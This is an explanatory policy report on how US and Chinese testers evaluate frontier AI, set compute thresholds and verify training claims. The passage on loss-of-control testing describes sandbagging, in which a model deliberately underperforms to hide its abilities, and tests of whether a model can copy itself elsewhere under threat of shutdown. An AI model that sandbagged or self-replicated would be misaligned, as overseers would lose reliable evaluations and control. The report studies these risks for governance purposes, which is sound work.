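*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical hacking test that Shanghai AI Lab used to evaluate cyber risk in models available by the end of January. The lab gives each model ordinary hacking tools and has it attack machines in 32 isolated computer environments. Seventeen contain a single machine with a known flaw. Seven contain several machines, and the model may have to work out which are vulnerable. Five require it to break into one machine and move from there to the next, and three put a firewall in the way. The model issues a command, reads the result and plans its next step until it finds a hidden piece of text that proves it got in or it runs out of steps.

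Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 0.335 out of 1. That score doesn't reflect what current models can do. Singer wrote that by May, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades.

Biological tests have to be less direct, because testers can't let a model help make a pathogen to see whether it works. Shanghai AI Lab gives models a faulty laboratory procedure and asks them to find the mistake, because a would-be attacker is likely to get stuck on such problems. It also asks them about hazardous biology and scores knowledge and refusals separately. Neither score measures how much further a beginner would get with the model than with a search engine. To measure that, researchers have to run a trial in which some people use the model and others don't.

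To assess the risk of loss of control, testers look at a model's behaviour as well as its skill. They check whether the model can install a working copy of itself on another machine, and in a newer version of the test they repeatedly threaten to shut the model down. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do, making every other result doubtful.

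### Why two laboratories disagree

Suppose a model breaks into a certain server in 20 percent of its attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt per server will report a success rate of about 20 percent on servers like this one. Shanghai AI Lab allows five attempts and counts a single success as a pass, so it would report

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

With 20 attempts, the figure would be 99 percent. All of these figures are valid because they reflect different kinds of use. A single attempt approximates the behavior of a casual user, while 20 attempts are closer to what a patient criminal would do.

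Other test conditions also affect the results. The Shanghai testers stopped a model after 80 steps on the single-machine tasks and 150 on the rest, and a higher limit might have let some models finish. Detailed instructions usually helped, but models sometimes failed with them and then succeeded with simple ones. An outside laboratory usually has to test a proprietary model with its safeguards on, while the company that made it can switch them off. If the test questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score will be too high.

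The total scores also depend on how the tasks are weighted. Liu and colleagues give more weight to the multi-machine and chained tasks, which puts the Chinese model GLM-4.7 ahead of another, MiniMax-M2.1, by 0.166 to 0.153. With equal weights, MiniMax would lead by 0.183 to 0.172. The paper is also inconsistent about whether any model got past a firewall. According to the text none did, but in the results three models, including Claude, each succeeded once in three tries. That one success supplies a fifth of Claude's total, and a minister who saw only the totals would not know it was in doubt.

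American and Chinese testers haven't always defined dangerous capabilities the same way. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. Both countries wanted standardised tests, but for different purposes. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, so a model could pass by refusing to discuss them. Under Biden's executive order on AI, the question was how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. The Shanghai tests suggest that the gap has since narrowed, at least among researchers.

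### What testers can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether cooperation in four areas of research could advance dangerous abilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let someone plant a weakness. They judged verification research and common protocols to be easier subjects than evaluations. This is awkward for the AI dialogue, because Bessent and many outside experts want to discuss such testing early on.

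The most sensitive part of an evaluation is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. An American who explains how to get the most alarming performance out of a model may therefore help Chinese developers improve theirs. A precise scoring system for a dangerous skill is also useful to anyone who wants to train a model in that skill. Singer would withhold specialist biological knowledge and the prompts that make models disclose sensitive data.

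Testers can still compare the number of attempts, step limits and statistics they use without revealing dangerous questions. They can use the same software, such as Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute or Singapore's Project Moonshot, and work openly on tests for false or biased answers. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure environments in which an outsider can run a test while its contents stay private.

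An American and a Chinese laboratory could sensibly start by testing the same older open-weight model on harmless questions, exchanging scores and settings, and finding out why the scores differ. Each could then apply the lessons to its own secret tests. Neither would have to promise anything, which is what supporters of parallel action prefer.

Scientists from both countries already work together on the research agenda. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. The committee members speak only for themselves. Participants in the related scientific exchange met on May 18 and 19, a few days after the Beijing summit.

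### The arithmetic of a computing limit

Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it can't know how the model will score on tests. Governments have therefore often set thresholds in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵.

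To see what 10²⁶ means in practice, take a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves when it runs at 40 percent of its top speed. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the training run needs

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 10,000 chips for 290 days.

A computing threshold soon becomes outdated because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability and chips keep getting faster. If, hypothetically, algorithms halved the computing needed every year and chips doubled in speed every two years, then after two years the same ability would take a quarter of the computing and an eighth of the chip time.

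| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Useful operations per chip per second | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 3,600 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 450 |

After four years, a company could use a sixteenth of the permitted computing to build a model as capable as the one that worried the negotiators. If the limit was meant to control that capability, it would then be far too high.

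If the aim was to single out the leading models, the same limit would have become too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says the computing used for frontier training doubles about every six months. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years, and officials would be reviewing many models well behind it.

A developer can also stay under a limit without waiting for progress. Ansari lists four ways that other researchers have identified: improving an existing model with a smaller extra training run, transferring abilities from a larger model, enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computing power when the model answers questions instead of when it learns. Each would need its own counting rule.

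Experts don't agree on a starting figure for a limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of computing. The strictest sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations and the loosest two set it at 10²⁷. A developer would need 290 H100 chips running for 100 days to reach the strictest limit, and 290,000 running for the same time to reach the loosest.

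### Limits based on ability, and who may change them

A threshold based on what a model can do stays useful longer, because it applies however the model acquired the ability. Shanghai AI Lab uses red lines for outcomes it considers unacceptable and yellow lines as early warnings. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line in the first round of tests, though some crossed yellow lines.

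*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues for setting the triggers lower when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model or monitor its use afterwards. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, co-wrote the framework, which is guidance and doesn't rule out publishing weights. But a stricter standard for open models is easier for Beijing to discuss if a Chinese developer has already proposed one.

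A model's ability is harder to measure than computing. If the governments set the threshold at 60 percent on a test with 100 independent questions, a model whose true rate is exactly 60 percent would usually score anywhere from 50 to 70 percent by chance. If the test has only 32 tasks, like the Shanghai hacking exam, the range is about 43 to 77 percent. Negotiators would have to decide how many retests a company gets and whether a borderline model counts as dangerous until someone shows that it isn't.

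Someone must therefore have authority to revise the figures between summits. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent, since its members can tighten the schedule for a gas it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. For AI, the presidents could set the goal and let a joint committee of experts change the figures once a year, by no more than a factor of ten. Ministers would decide on larger changes.

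That restriction is needed because a revision can shift the burden from one country to the other. A ban on very large training runs mainly restricts the country with the most chips, currently the United States. Lowering the threshold for mandatory testing extends the requirement to smaller companies, including Chinese ones with less computing power.

### What a government would have to check

Verification begins when a company or government declares what it has done with its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the rest of the job into checking four claims: that the declared models came from the declared training, that they have the required properties (for instance, they passed a test), that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

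The methods below check different parts of this. The readiness ratings draw on Ansari and on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it could detect | How ready it is | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Trade data are usable now; a full registry needs some engineering | Who owns how many chips |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | In use | Little that a rival can't already see |
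| Data-centre inspection | Extra chips and false claims about equipment | Technically ready; needs consent | Hardware, layout and security systems |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Computing that nobody declared | Rough readings now; precise accounting needs research | How busy a site is, and when |
| Taps on the links between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Needs research | Models, data and code, unless the device keeps them confidential |
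| Security features inside chips | What a chip ran, and how much | Years away at the required standard | The same, plus details of the chip's design |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and faked records | Little new technology needed; results uncertain | Company secrets, and employees to retaliation |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | In use; results uncertain | Sources and methods, if a government shows its evidence |

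### Finding the chips

Counting chips works fairly well because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million. But 29,000 chips is only about 3 percent of a million, so the untraced chips could still support many forbidden training runs.

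Satellites can help find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling towers on a rather small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten wouldn't rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

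Because of these limits, the choice of threshold depends partly on what can be verified. A run on 29,000 H100s at one site is hard to hide. In the example above, 450 new chips would complete the same run four years later, and satellites would not detect them.

### Checking what the chips did

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre without learning what they were used for. One way to find out is to repeat part of the work. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and a record of the data it used. The inspector picks some of the intervals between saved copies at random, reruns the training for those intervals on computers that both sides trust, and checks that each rerun produces the next saved copy.

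If a company had faked 5 percent of the intervals, 60 random checks would catch at least one fake 95 percent of the time. If it had faked only 1 percent, the same checks would catch one 45 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues warn that such sampling can miss small violations, and researchers still need tests for data and code designed to fool the check.

Rerunning declared work can't reveal work that the company left out. To detect it, the inspector needs to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, for instance by using power readings. If the comparison is accurate to within 5 percent at a site with 100,000 H100s, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected. Those chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations but only 36 days to perform the reduced amount in the last row of the computing table, so an instrument that is accurate enough this year could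 no longer be accurate enough in four years.

Chips that record their own activity would leave less room for error. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Trust is as much of a problem as time, because each government would be suspicious of a recording device in the other country's chips. Devices outside the chip are easier for both sides to take apart and examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without a processor that both sides trust. Experts would still have to check this raw evidence of computing use against the company's account.

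Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties most need are the least mature, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty soon. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because tamper-proof equipment is unrealistic.

Whistleblowing is the alternative that needs the least new technology. A large secret project involves many engineers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower scheme depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are, and that a state may punish those who report it. An American employee can at least call a journalist, but a Chinese employee who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk an espionage charge. Whistleblowing would therefore probably reveal more about American violations than about Chinese ones.

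Promises about models with published weights are much easier to check than other promises. Anyone can compare the published file with the one the testers examined, and outsiders could also rerun the test. But they would discover a breach only after the dangerous model was already on thousands of computers, and a promise is worth little if the violator benefits before anyone finds out.

For models that stay private, Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot schemes and trying to defeat each verification method before anyone relies on it. The two governments could start with one data centre each and an old model whose secrets no longer matter, much as Washington and Moscow measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. Even a pilot carries some risk. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors could learn about a site's weaknesses and that a partner could build a hidden flaw into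 a jointly designed device. They suggest developing the technology in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

### Who can settle what

An expert committee would need an institution behind it in each country. In the United States, that would be CAISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association didn't appear set up to test models itself, so a useful Chinese team would probably also include Shanghai AI Lab, the standards committee and the internet regulator.

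The table lists the matters in this section, and some from the military and incident talks, with the lowest level that could settle each. "Experts" means officials and scientists with a standing mandate to decide within set limits without waiting for a summit.

| Matter | Who can settle it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to limit models or only test them | Presidents | It affects each country's place in the AI race |
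| How much risk of undetected cheating to accept | Presidents | No measurement can answer it |
| Whether to admit foreign inspectors | Presidents | It opens sensitive sites to a rival |
| What counts as a major military action | Presidents | It could restrict war plans, including over Taiwan |
| Which companies must test and report | Ministers, with new laws where needed | Companies need a legal duty |
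| What experts may tell the other side | Ministers | Several agencies and companies own the secrets |
| What happens when a model fails a test | Ministers | Someone must be able to delay a release |
| Large changes to a threshold | Ministers | They shift costs between the countries |
| Which AI incidents require a warning | Ministers, on expert advice | It commits several agencies to disclose failures |
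| Attempts, step limits and scoring in a test | Experts | The choice depends on how models and attackers behave |
| Yearly changes to a threshold within a set range | Experts | Chips and algorithms improve between summits |
| How many training intervals to recheck | Experts | It follows from the accepted risk of cheating |
| Approval of sensors and network taps | Experts | Engineers from both sides must take them apart |
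| The format of an incident message | Experts | Operators know what they need to stop an agent |
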